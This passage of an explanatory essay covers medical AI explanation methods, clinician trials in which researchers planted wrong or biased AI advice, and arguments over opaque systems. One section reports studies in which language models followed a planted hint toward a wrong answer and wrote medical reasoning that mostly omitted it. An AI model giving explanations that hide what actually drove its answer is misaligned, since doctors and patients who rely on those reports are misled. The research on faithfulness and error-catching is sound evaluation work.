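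With 30 facts, there are more than a billion combinations of known and unknown facts, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs on the same model and the same case can rank different facts highest, even when the sizes of the values look stable. Its example is a credit decision, but the calculation is the same for patients. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision threshold, and that the "average" patient may not resemble any typical case.

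*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who sees how much a patient's age contributed to a prediction and assumes, perhaps wrongly, that age would contribute about as much for similar patients of a similar age. Even a chart of age's contribution for many patients can misrepresent how the prediction would change if only age changed. The exception is a purely additive model, which scores each fact separately and is already easy to read.

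Attributions still contain a good deal of information. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tested how well explanations from four methods could reproduce an opaque model's predictions. SHAP did best, and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for slightly altered versions of a case, did worst. SHAP might well have exposed the asthma pattern in the neural networks if someone had checked its explanations for many patients with asthma and seen that the condition consistently lowered their predicted risk. But such an audit relies on the developer being honest. Popoola and Sheppard cite work showing that a developer can build a discriminatory model that SHAP and LIME make look fair.

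### Heat maps on images

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's output. A simple version calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Visual explanations like these are by far the most common kind in radiology, according to *Explainable AI*, a review of the field. They are relevant to treatment when a scan leads directly to action, such as a biopsy.

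A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights a shadow on a lung, the network may have responded to the shadow's edge, its density or a wire lying across it. The map therefore doesn't establish that the network recognised the disease, though a doctor who sees the right area highlighted may assume that it did.

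Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that heat-map tools consistently did worse than radiologists at spotting abnormalities on chest X-rays. This is a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease, but the comparison can't show why a map is misplaced. The map may misrepresent a network that used the right area, or it may accurately show that the network relied on something irrelevant, such as a label on the film.

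Researchers can test the map by scrambling the network's internal numbers and redrawing the map. If the new map still highlights sensible places, those highlights can't come from what the network learned. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. The software alters facts about the patient, reruns the system, and keeps the smallest change that leads to a different recommendation. Suppose a system recommends an antibiotic other than nitrofurantoin for the woman with the bladder infection. The counterfactual might be that it would have recommended nitrofurantoin if her kidney result had been above 45. Her doctor sees that the result is four years old and orders a new test.

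Anyone with access to the system can easily check the statement by entering a result of 46 and seeing what happens. If the system's answers vary from run to run, the check needs several runs. A chatbot's claim about what would have changed its advice needs the same check, because the model may have generated the claim without running the altered case.

A counterfactual can correctly describe how a system's prediction would change and still be false about the patient. "Your risk of dying would be lower if you had asthma" is an accurate counterfactual for the pneumonia models. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) tested less obviously absurd statements on ten clinicians, such as that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce a patient's risk by 15%. The clinicians rated the statements 4.2 out of 5 on average, and one praised them as "actionable guidance for patient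 counseling". But the model had learned only that people with lower cholesterol had lower risk. A doctor needs evidence from drug trials to know how much a patient would benefit from lowering her cholesterol.

Most outputs also have many counterfactuals. The system might have recommended nitrofurantoin if the woman had been ten years younger, or if she had not been taking another medicine. Developers decide which changes count as small, and so which counterfactual the doctor sees.

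### Retrieved citations

The links in a retrieval system such as OpenEvidence answer the question of what published evidence supports a recommendation.

A link can mislead if the source doesn't support the claim, or supports it only for other patients, as with the heart-drug guideline and the frail 80-year-old woman. A list of sources may also leave out a trial that points the other way. The model might have given the same advice without the cited passage, because it had learned that advice in training.

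Developers can test whether a cited passage influenced the answer by changing the dose in it from 100 mg to 50 mg and asking the system again. If the answer remains 100 mg, the passage didn't determine the dose. A system that switched to 50 mg would have a more faithful citation but give worse advice. When a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe, the source's support for the treatment usually matters more than its influence on the model, and the doctor can check that support by reading the source.

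Some published figures for "faithfulness" measure only whether an explanation agrees with the text the model was given. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026), for example, reports that 91% to 96% of ChatGPT's explanations were faithful in this sense. Such explanations can still leave out what determined the model's output.

### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. These written steps can influence the answer because each new piece of text depends on the text before it. But the model also does a lot of calculation that never appears as text, and this calculation may determine the answer before the model writes its reasons.

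*The AI Black Box* (MGH CLAI, Massachusetts General Hospital, 2025) distinguishes problems that a model can solve only by working through written steps from simpler problems, where it writes steps out of a habit learned in training. The written reasoning is more likely to be informative for the harder problems, but even then it may omit something that influenced the answer. A system could give acceptable reasons in every case and still recommend less treatment for patients with a certain kind of insurance. That pattern would be visible only in a comparison of many patients.

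A model's written reasoning is more like a colleague's explanation than a SHAP chart is, and it can contain medical arguments that a doctor can check. Researchers have to test separately, by experiment, whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The usual test of an explanation is to alter the stated reason and see whether the output changes. If a system recommends an antibiotic "because the patient's kidneys are healthy", its advice should depend on the state of her kidneys. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) describes two versions of this test for feature attribution. Researchers can remove the facts with the highest scores and retrain the model, or shuffle those facts among patients and measure how much the predictions change.

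*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) applied the idea to six language models and 150 questions based on the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, and Bolla and colleagues conclude that the answers did not depend on most of the cited concepts.

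The score is a poor measure of faithfulness for two reasons. If three facts in a case each point to the same diagnosis, the model may have used all three even though deleting any one would leave its answer unchanged. Language models also sometimes change their answers by chance, which raises the score. A model that picked one of five options at random would change its answer after 80% of deletions and so appear far more faithful than the six real models, whose scores ranged from 13% to 33%.

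Chance probably affected the paper's results. In its worked example, GPT-4o-mini cited DiGeorge syndrome to explain its answer about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. The answer changed when the researchers deleted the syndrome from the question, so they counted it as a genuine cause of the answer. But the syndrome was the model's own conclusion and doesn't appear in the paper's case summary, so there was apparently nothing to delete.

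The same problem affects the paper's finding that deletions changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach right answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons later. But models may simply have lower confidence in their wrong answers, which would make those answers change more easily. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to ask each unaltered question several times and subtract the changes that occur without any deletion.

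In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 exam questions. Each model quoted the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning, and the researchers blacked out one quotation at a time. About 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The researchers also report that deletions helped more often than they harmed, but all three models became slightly less accurate. They compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT gave only eight wrong answers, so a few corrections produced a high rate.

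Their other main experiment is much more convincing. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT then chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points, far more than chance could explain. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. The researchers detected mentions with a keyword search, which could miss subtle ones, but manual spot checks matched its results.

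Many of these explanations therefore gave medical reasons for an answer that the model had chosen because of the hint. A paper cited in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) responds to such findings by arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The stated reasons may have played some part. But a doctor who wants a second opinion needs to know whether the system reached its view independently, and he can't learn this from an explanation that leaves out the hint. If he types "I'm planning to give nitrofurantoin, is that right?", a well-argued yes is weak confirmation. He would learn more by describing the case without his plan. The effect may be smaller in practice, though, because a doctor's passing remark is less forceful than a statement that option B is correct.

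Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of models that interpret medical images, points out that the answer may change either because it depends on the model's reasoning or because the model defers to whatever text it is given. A test has to distinguish these two causes before a changed answer can count as evidence of faithful reasoning.

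### Can post-hoc explanations justify a decision?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that post-hoc explanations cannot validate an individual decision. A SHAP chart only approximates how the model reached its output, and even a perfect account of the model would not establish whether the output is right for the patient. The asthma rule, for example, was dangerous even though anyone could read exactly what the model did.

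In a 2020 talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi argued that developers and hospitals should use explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases. She said doctors mainly need to know when a system is likely to be wrong.

Other critics go further. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Boris Babic and colleagues call what users gain "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the system better. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so the original would be unnecessary. Her argument holds for explanations that have to reproduce every output, but a counterfactual makes only one narrow claim about the model, and that claim can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of it.

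Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations while accepting that they only approximate the system's reasoning. They argue that simplified models help scientists understand the world despite being literally false, and that an explanation can similarly help a doctor predict how the system's output would change with the input. They also cite evidence that explanations sometimes make doctors working with AI more accurate. In their view, explanations can help justify a decision when doctors combine them with information about how the developers built and tested the system. They do not claim that explanations alone solve the problem of opacity.

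Their most interesting argument is that critics apply a double standard. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, yet we rely on those explanations. If a specialist recommends nitrofurantoin out of habit and then gives sound reasons for it, the reasons still support the prescription.

The comparison works when the system gives reasons that a doctor can check. If its explanation mentions that a urine culture showed bacteria sensitive to nitrofurantoin, and the result confirms this, the doctor has a good reason to prescribe the drug, however the system reached its recommendation. But the culture result justifies the prescription, and the explanation only drew the doctor's attention to it. A SHAP value of +0.2 for the patient's age gives the doctor nothing comparable to check.

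An unfaithful explanation may justify today's prescription and still mislead a doctor about what the system will recommend for the next patient. The paper's preprint, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), by Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, gives a similar example of a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money when he really fears for his own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but finding the money wouldn't change his mind.

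Ghassemi and her co-authors are therefore right that a post-hoc explanation can't validate a decision by itself, but it can still contribute, as Hatherley and colleagues rightly argue, mainly by pointing to something a doctor can verify in another way.

### Finding a fault or contesting an output

An explanation can more easily give a doctor a reason to reject a recommendation than a reason to accept it. One wrong fact in the explanation may be enough to undermine the advice, but a plausible explanation can accompany bad advice as well as good.

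| Method | Finding a fault in the system | Contesting one output |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of an interpretable model | Yes, if someone recognises the pattern as wrong | Yes, because they show exactly how each fact contributed |
| Feature attribution | Yes, as a lead from many patients that developers then test | Not by itself, though it may suggest a fact to recheck |
| Heat map | Sometimes, if it repeatedly highlights something irrelevant and passes the scrambling test | No |
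| Counterfactual | Yes, if changing an irrelevant fact changes the advice | Yes, if the decisive fact is wrong or out of date |
| Retrieved citation | Only faults in finding or using sources | Yes, if the source doesn't support the advice for this patient |
| Written reasoning | Sometimes, when repeated errors suggest a fault to test | Yes, if the advice rests on a stated fact or argument that proves wrong |

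For the woman with the bladder infection, the most useful explanations are the counterfactual about her kidney result and a guideline that covers patients like her. The doctor can use the counterfactual to find out whether the system relied on an outdated test, and the guideline to give her a reason for the prescription that doesn't depend on the system.

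## Whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations

Makers of medical AI often say that a clinician reviews every output before it affects a patient. How much this review protects patients depends on how often clinicians notice bad advice. Researchers have measured this by deliberately giving clinicians bad advice.

### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following advice when the clinician's own judgement would have been better. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that was better than the clinician's own judgement.

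A hospital needs to know both the share of correct recommendations that its doctors follow and the share of wrong ones that they reject, because doctors with the same overall acceptance rate can differ in how many errors they catch. Suppose a system recommends antibiotics for 100 patients and is right for 80 of them. One doctor accepts exactly those 80 recommendations. Another also accepts 80, but without regard to their quality, so about 64 are right and 16 are wrong. The second doctor also rejects about 16 correct recommendations.

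Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured how often doctors would stop unsafe and safe AI recommendations on a simulated ward. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis, played by a mannequin, with a bedside chart, a working monitor and a researcher acting as the nurse. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI system. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe (extreme over- or underdoses). The researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the system if it were about to give its doses automatically. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

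The paper's summary gives 92% instead of 83% because it also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior doctor would have rejected the advice. The 29% figure doesn't include such cases, so 83% is the fairer comparison.

If doctors reviewed an antibiotic system this well, and it erred in 80 of 1,000 patients, they would stop 66 of the errors and miss 14. They would also stop about 267 of the 920 good recommendations, so four out of five rejections would be mistaken. In sepsis, though, a doctor who rejects a safe dose may prefer another safe dose. The labels seem sound, since doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of them, according to a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*.

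A doctor can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose). A doctor who starts at 0.10, sees advice of 0.50 and settles on 0.20 has moved a quarter of the way to the advised dose. Influence on this measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. On average, vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice, mainly because the unsafe advice was further from what doctors had planned.

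### Wrong advice about antidepressants

An error is harder to spot when the wrong option is a common drug and not an extreme dose. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice. Each clinician saw five scenarios without advice and twelve with a recommendation that the researchers had made up. Eight of the recommendations were right and four were wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure, for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

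Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with right advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. The gain from right advice could be due to chance, but the loss from wrong advice was statistically significant. Two-thirds of the advice was right, so the gain and loss cancelled out, leaving an average of 0.356 with advice. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that such a tool would improve decisions only if fewer than about a third of its recommendations were wrong.

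Clinicians also often failed to use good advice, as doctors did in the NOHARM study. In the scenarios where the advice was right, they scored 0.384, but would have scored 1 if they had followed it. The design may be part of the reason, because the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians had no chance to learn how far to trust any of them.

The clinicians were about equally confident whether the advice was right, wrong or absent, with average ratings between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug less often than those with no familiarity (5% against 34%). But greater familiarity was associated with slightly lower accuracy, so their scepticism doesn't seem to have helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

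### How far advice moves a dose

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions. It did not measure whether the advice improved them, because sepsis treatment has no agreed right dose. The researchers showed 86 intensive care doctors a series of sepsis patients. For each patient, the doctors saw either no advice, the doses that past doctors had given in similar cases, the AI Clinician's dose, or the AI Clinician's dose with an explanation.

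Seeing the AI's dose shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with 85 ml when the dose came with an explanation. The shift in vasopressor doses was also about the same with and without the explanation. Seeing doses that other doctors had given in the past shifted fluid prescriptions by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that doctors trust AI more than their colleagues, because the colleagues' doses were shown as a chart with a wide spread and the AI's as a single number.

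The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. A hospital that asks its doctors whether explanations help them will therefore learn little about how the explanations affect their decisions.

### Adapting poor advice in complex sepsis

Sivaraman and colleagues found that their sepsis system did worse in complex cases, then tested what doctors would do with its advice in six such cases. Each of the 228 American critical care physicians chose a treatment for the next four hours in four to six of the cases. Five experts had already rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case without seeing the AI's advice. A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating.

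The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one kind of advice and withheld it for one randomly chosen case.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice led to significantly different decisions from no advice. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077), and it was significantly better than advice on which options to avoid.

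The researchers had planned to compare the experts' seven-point ratings, but switched to the share of optimal choices because it was easier to interpret. The planned analysis gave the same pattern of significant results, but a smaller advantage for the single recommendation over no advice (odds ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.67). One secondary analysis, which adjusted for the quality of the advice and counted good treatments as well as the best ones, did find a significant advantage over no advice. Since this was one of several ways of analysing the same data, the experiment should be repeated before the result is taken as evidence that the advice helps.

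The large gap between 56.3% and 31.8% still needs explaining. Physicians who received advice chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. A hospital that recorded only whether physicians accepted the advice would conclude that they had ignored the system about three-quarters of the time.

Many physicians instead chose a treatment close to the recommended one. The researchers arranged treatments on a grid of fluids and vasopressors, and called a treatment adjacent if it was one step from the recommendation. For example, if the system recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor is adjacent. When the advice was poor, physicians chose adjacent treatments 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice. When it was good, they chose them 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7%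 without advice. In the cases with poor advice, adjacent treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away.

Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They think a surprising recommendation made physicians reassess the patient and then shift their decision partway towards it. Comments from seven participants support this. They wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, and five of them had seen the single recommendation.

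Physicians may instead have split the difference between their own plan and the AI's recommendation. That would also put them near the recommendation, and it would look like good judgment if the best treatment happened to be there. The published averages imply that the single recommendation was poor in only four of the six cases, so the result depends heavily on where the best treatment was in those four. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data. The increase in physicians choosing the recommended treatment itself was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so some over-reliance remained.

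Over-reliance was easier to see in the other formats, which were meant to leave physicians more room to think. When the system listed poor treatments as "options to consider", physicians chose them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for unaided physicians. When the system wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

### Biased models and erroneous chatbots

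The largest of these experiments concerns diagnosis. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each clinician was meant to see two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

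| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 points | −11.3 points |
| Prediction with heat map | +4.4 points | −9.1 points |

These are changes from an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, accuracy was about 2.3 points higher when heat maps were shown, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points lower to 7.2 points higher. Without heat maps, a biased prediction reduced accuracy by nearly four times as much as a standard one improved it. If a fifth of a system's predictions were biased like this, the benefit would disappear.

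*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a later randomised trial, compared physicians who could consult language-model advice containing errors with physicians who could consult error-free advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the others scored 14 percentage points lower. Both groups had AI advice, so the difference measures the harm from wrong advice compared with right advice, although the newsletter describes it as the effect of exposure to AI. Physicians without any AI might have scored anywhere in between. The same calculation for the study by Jabbour and colleagues also gives a difference of about 14 points (2.9 + 11.3). The language-model trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), names ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model, but newer models' errors could be just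 as persuasive.

Experience helps clinicians catch wrong recommendations, but even very experienced ones miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

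The rate at which clinicians catch wrong recommendations varies between studies. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of a skin problem in which 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice, compared with 83% on the simulated ward. The rate probably depends on how obvious the error is and how well the doctor could have managed without help. If so, generalists who consult a tool because a case is outside their field may be less likely to catch its errors.

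### Why explanations help in some studies and not in others

Explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice in the experiments on antidepressants or chest X-rays. But Nagendran and colleagues also cite work by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors who were not radiologists read X-rays more accurately when correct advice came with an explanation. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

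The most important factor in testing an explanation is whether the advice was right. An explanation that merely makes clinicians more willing to follow advice will improve their decisions when the advice is right and worsen them when it is wrong. Researchers who test only right advice therefore can't tell whether an explanation helped clinicians understand the advice or just persuaded them to follow it.

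It may also matter whether the explanation contains anything the reader can check. In the antidepressant study, one kind of explanation listed four true facts from the patient's history, which gave clinicians nothing to refute. Their accuracy when the advice was wrong was 0.262. Another kind quoted prescribing rules, including reasons not to use a drug, which clinicians could compare with the patient in front of them. Accuracy was 0.327 with these explanations and 0.298 with none. These differences could all be due to chance, so Jacobs and colleagues did not show that listing facts makes wrong advice more harmful. But the order is what one would expect if explanations help mainly by giving the doctor something to verify.

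Even when an explanation is accurate, clinicians may have to make a difficult inference to spot an error. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one of the biased models, which predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was relying on age instead of evidence of infection. Jabbour and colleagues found no clear sign that clinicians made these inferences.

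Doctors may also not look at the AI's explanations. On the simulated ward, 19 of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but not significantly more often at the explanations. They also didn't go back to the chart or the monitor more often to find out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised the unsafe doses as extreme without needing an explanation.

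Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that a language model's written reasoning is worse than useless as an explanation, because it makes the model look like a thinking expert to whom users should defer. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it in an experiment. In the antidepressant study, accuracy with wrong advice was about the same with no explanation as with a placebo explanation, which stated that the recommendations were based on patients' diagnostic codes. This is a little evidence against the broader idea that any explanation increases trust. But several fluent paragraphs of medical reasoning could well be more persuasive than one line about codes.

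### From the experiment to the ward

Written cases, or vignettes, lack the time pressure of a ward. Festor and colleagues built a realistic room, but even they let doctors take as long as they wanted and planned for about seven minutes per patient. A doctor who has twenty patients and keeps being interrupted may check advice less carefully. But he can also examine a real patient, see how she responds to the first dose and adjust the treatment. His patient could also die, and worries about liability may push him towards or away from the advice.

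The experiments also contain far more errors than a usable system should make. A third of the recommendations were wrong in the antidepressant and simulated-ward studies, and half of the predictions in the X-ray study came from a biased model. If errors are rare, doctors may stop looking for them. Doctors could then catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves, although the total number reaching patients might also fall.

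The limited evidence from real clinics doesn't suggest that doctors copy whatever they are shown. Clinicians in Nairobi seldom followed AI Consult's red alerts in full. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared physicians' notes from visits with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and the treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the physicians would have caught errors, because physicians who barely read the chatbot's output would have written similar notes.

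### Review practices

The best-known remedy is for the doctor to record his own judgement before seeing the system's. For the woman with the bladder infection, he would write down which antibiotic he would prescribe before opening the tool. The doctors on the simulated ward did this and stopped most of the unsafe advice, though they still changed their prescriptions in 46% of the simulated cases after seeing the advice. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so nobody can say how much the practice contributed. Sivaraman and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which interventions that made people think for themselves reduced over-reliance, but that study was not done with clinicians. The evidence for treatment decisions is therefore suggestive at best.

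Recording a doctor's judgement before they see the AI's recommendation is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and provides data that an acceptance rate omits. Once specialists have rated a sample of the recommendations, the hospital can calculate how often its doctors abandoned a good plan for a bad recommendation, and how often they kept a bad plan despite a good one.

Some evidence also supports asking a colleague as a safeguard. Doctors on the simulated ward wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice and in 57% after they saw unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked much more often than senior ones, so a hospital that relies on this safeguard needs a senior doctor who is free to answer. The experiment did not test whether the second opinions would have been right. A colleague can also make things worse. When the nurse, following a script, pressed doctors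 to let unsafe advice go ahead, two of the 38 gave in, both junior.

The evidence on screen design is somewhat better because it comes from a randomised comparison. A single clear recommendation led to better decisions than a list of treatments to avoid. That result comes from only six complex sepsis cases, and even the single recommendation did not lead to significantly better decisions than no advice.

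Training in AI is a weak safeguard by itself, since the physicians who did worse with erroneous chatbot advice had all received some. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether training reduced the damage. Another idea is to warn doctors when an answer may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 72 physicians, using a reminder of the model's usual accuracy and a coloured confidence signal for each case. Such a signal can help only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong, which is doubtful for atypical patients.

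A hospital can also plant errors in simulated cases, as these researchers did, to measure how often its own doctors catch them. No study here shows that this makes doctors better at catching errors, but it would give the hospital a catch rate to compare with the vendor's error rate. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, such as advice to restart all of a frail patient's heart drugs. If they were all wildly excessive doses, the doctors' review would look safer than it is.

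## Deciding whether to use a system whose failures cannot be inspected

Clinicians miss some wrong recommendations, so a hospital that uses an opaque system has to expect some to reach patients. If nobody can find out why these failures happen or which patients they will affect, the hospital has to decide whether it may use the system at all.

Holm describes two opposing views on when a doctor may rely on an opaque system. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor also needs to know why the system produced a particular output. Most people in the debate qualify their view, allowing some opaque systems and restricting others.

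### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The best-known argument for using opaque systems comes from the philosopher Alex John London:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work in trials, even when nobody knows how they work.
2. An opaque system that does well in tests is like such a treatment.
3. So doctors may rightly use the system too.

Doctors used aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls comparing AI to such treatments a consistency argument, because it means judging AI by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

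London adds that choosing a simpler but less accurate model puts patients at risk. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients can expect some other benefit that makes up for the extra errors. But he would restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

His argument is stronger because some treatments had a good explanation but turned out badly, as the heart drugs encainide and flecainide did. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes, on the theory that taking more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that women lived just as long after less drastic operations.

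### How drugs fail and how models fail

The best reply to London is that his second premise is false. Doctors don't know why lithium works, but they know a great deal about how it fails. The kidneys remove lithium from the blood, so it can build up to a dangerous level in patients whose kidneys work poorly. Doctors can know this without understanding how lithium affects mood.

| | Lithium | An opaque system that recommends antibiotics |
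|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk? | People with poor kidney function, people who are dehydrated, and people taking certain painkillers or blood-pressure drugs | Known only for the groups that someone thought to test |
| What are the warning signs? | Tremor, vomiting and confusion, and a high level in a blood test | Often none, because a wrong recommendation can look just like a right one |
| What does a small change do? | A slightly higher dose usually has a slightly larger effect | A trivial change in the input can switch the advice |
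| What can the doctor do? | Lower the dose or stop the drug | Check each recommendation against other evidence, if there is any |

However, it took time to learn how drugs fail. Parents and doctors had given aspirin to children for about eighty years before studies in the early 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the liver and brain and can kill. Researchers found the link by comparing children who had the syndrome with similar children who didn't. Health authorities then warned parents not to give aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox, although nobody knew how the drug contributed to the syndrome.

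A hospital can study an opaque system in the same way, by comparing its errors across groups of patients. The drug analogy therefore supports using a system when researchers have established which patients it fails, but gives much less support when they know only that its overall error rate is good. The comparison is possible only if the records include the feature that the failures share, somebody thinks to look for it, and the developers leave the system unchanged long enough to collect the data.

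London's supporters can also compare the system with a doctor. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, report the argument that other people's minds are about as opaque as AI systems. A doctor is a better comparison than lithium because both the doctor and the system choose treatments. But a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, and a colleague with different blind spots may notice it. If a hundred hospitals use the same system, its blind spot affects patients in all of them.

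### Reliability without understanding

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque systems with a theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, hospital staff use an opaque system to calculate chemotherapy doses. The staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is reliable, even though nobody can follow its calculation.

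Evidence of reliability comes from outside the system. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and test whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a simplification in it. They can also consider its record of successes and failures in use and the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that using a second model to explain an opaque one only moves the problem to the second model, which needs justifying too. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read, which needs no second model to explain it.

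Durán and Jongsma think reliability can justify believing a system's result. They consider it "necessary, but not sufficient" for acting on that result. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a serious infection. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors and patients still have to weigh up what to do.

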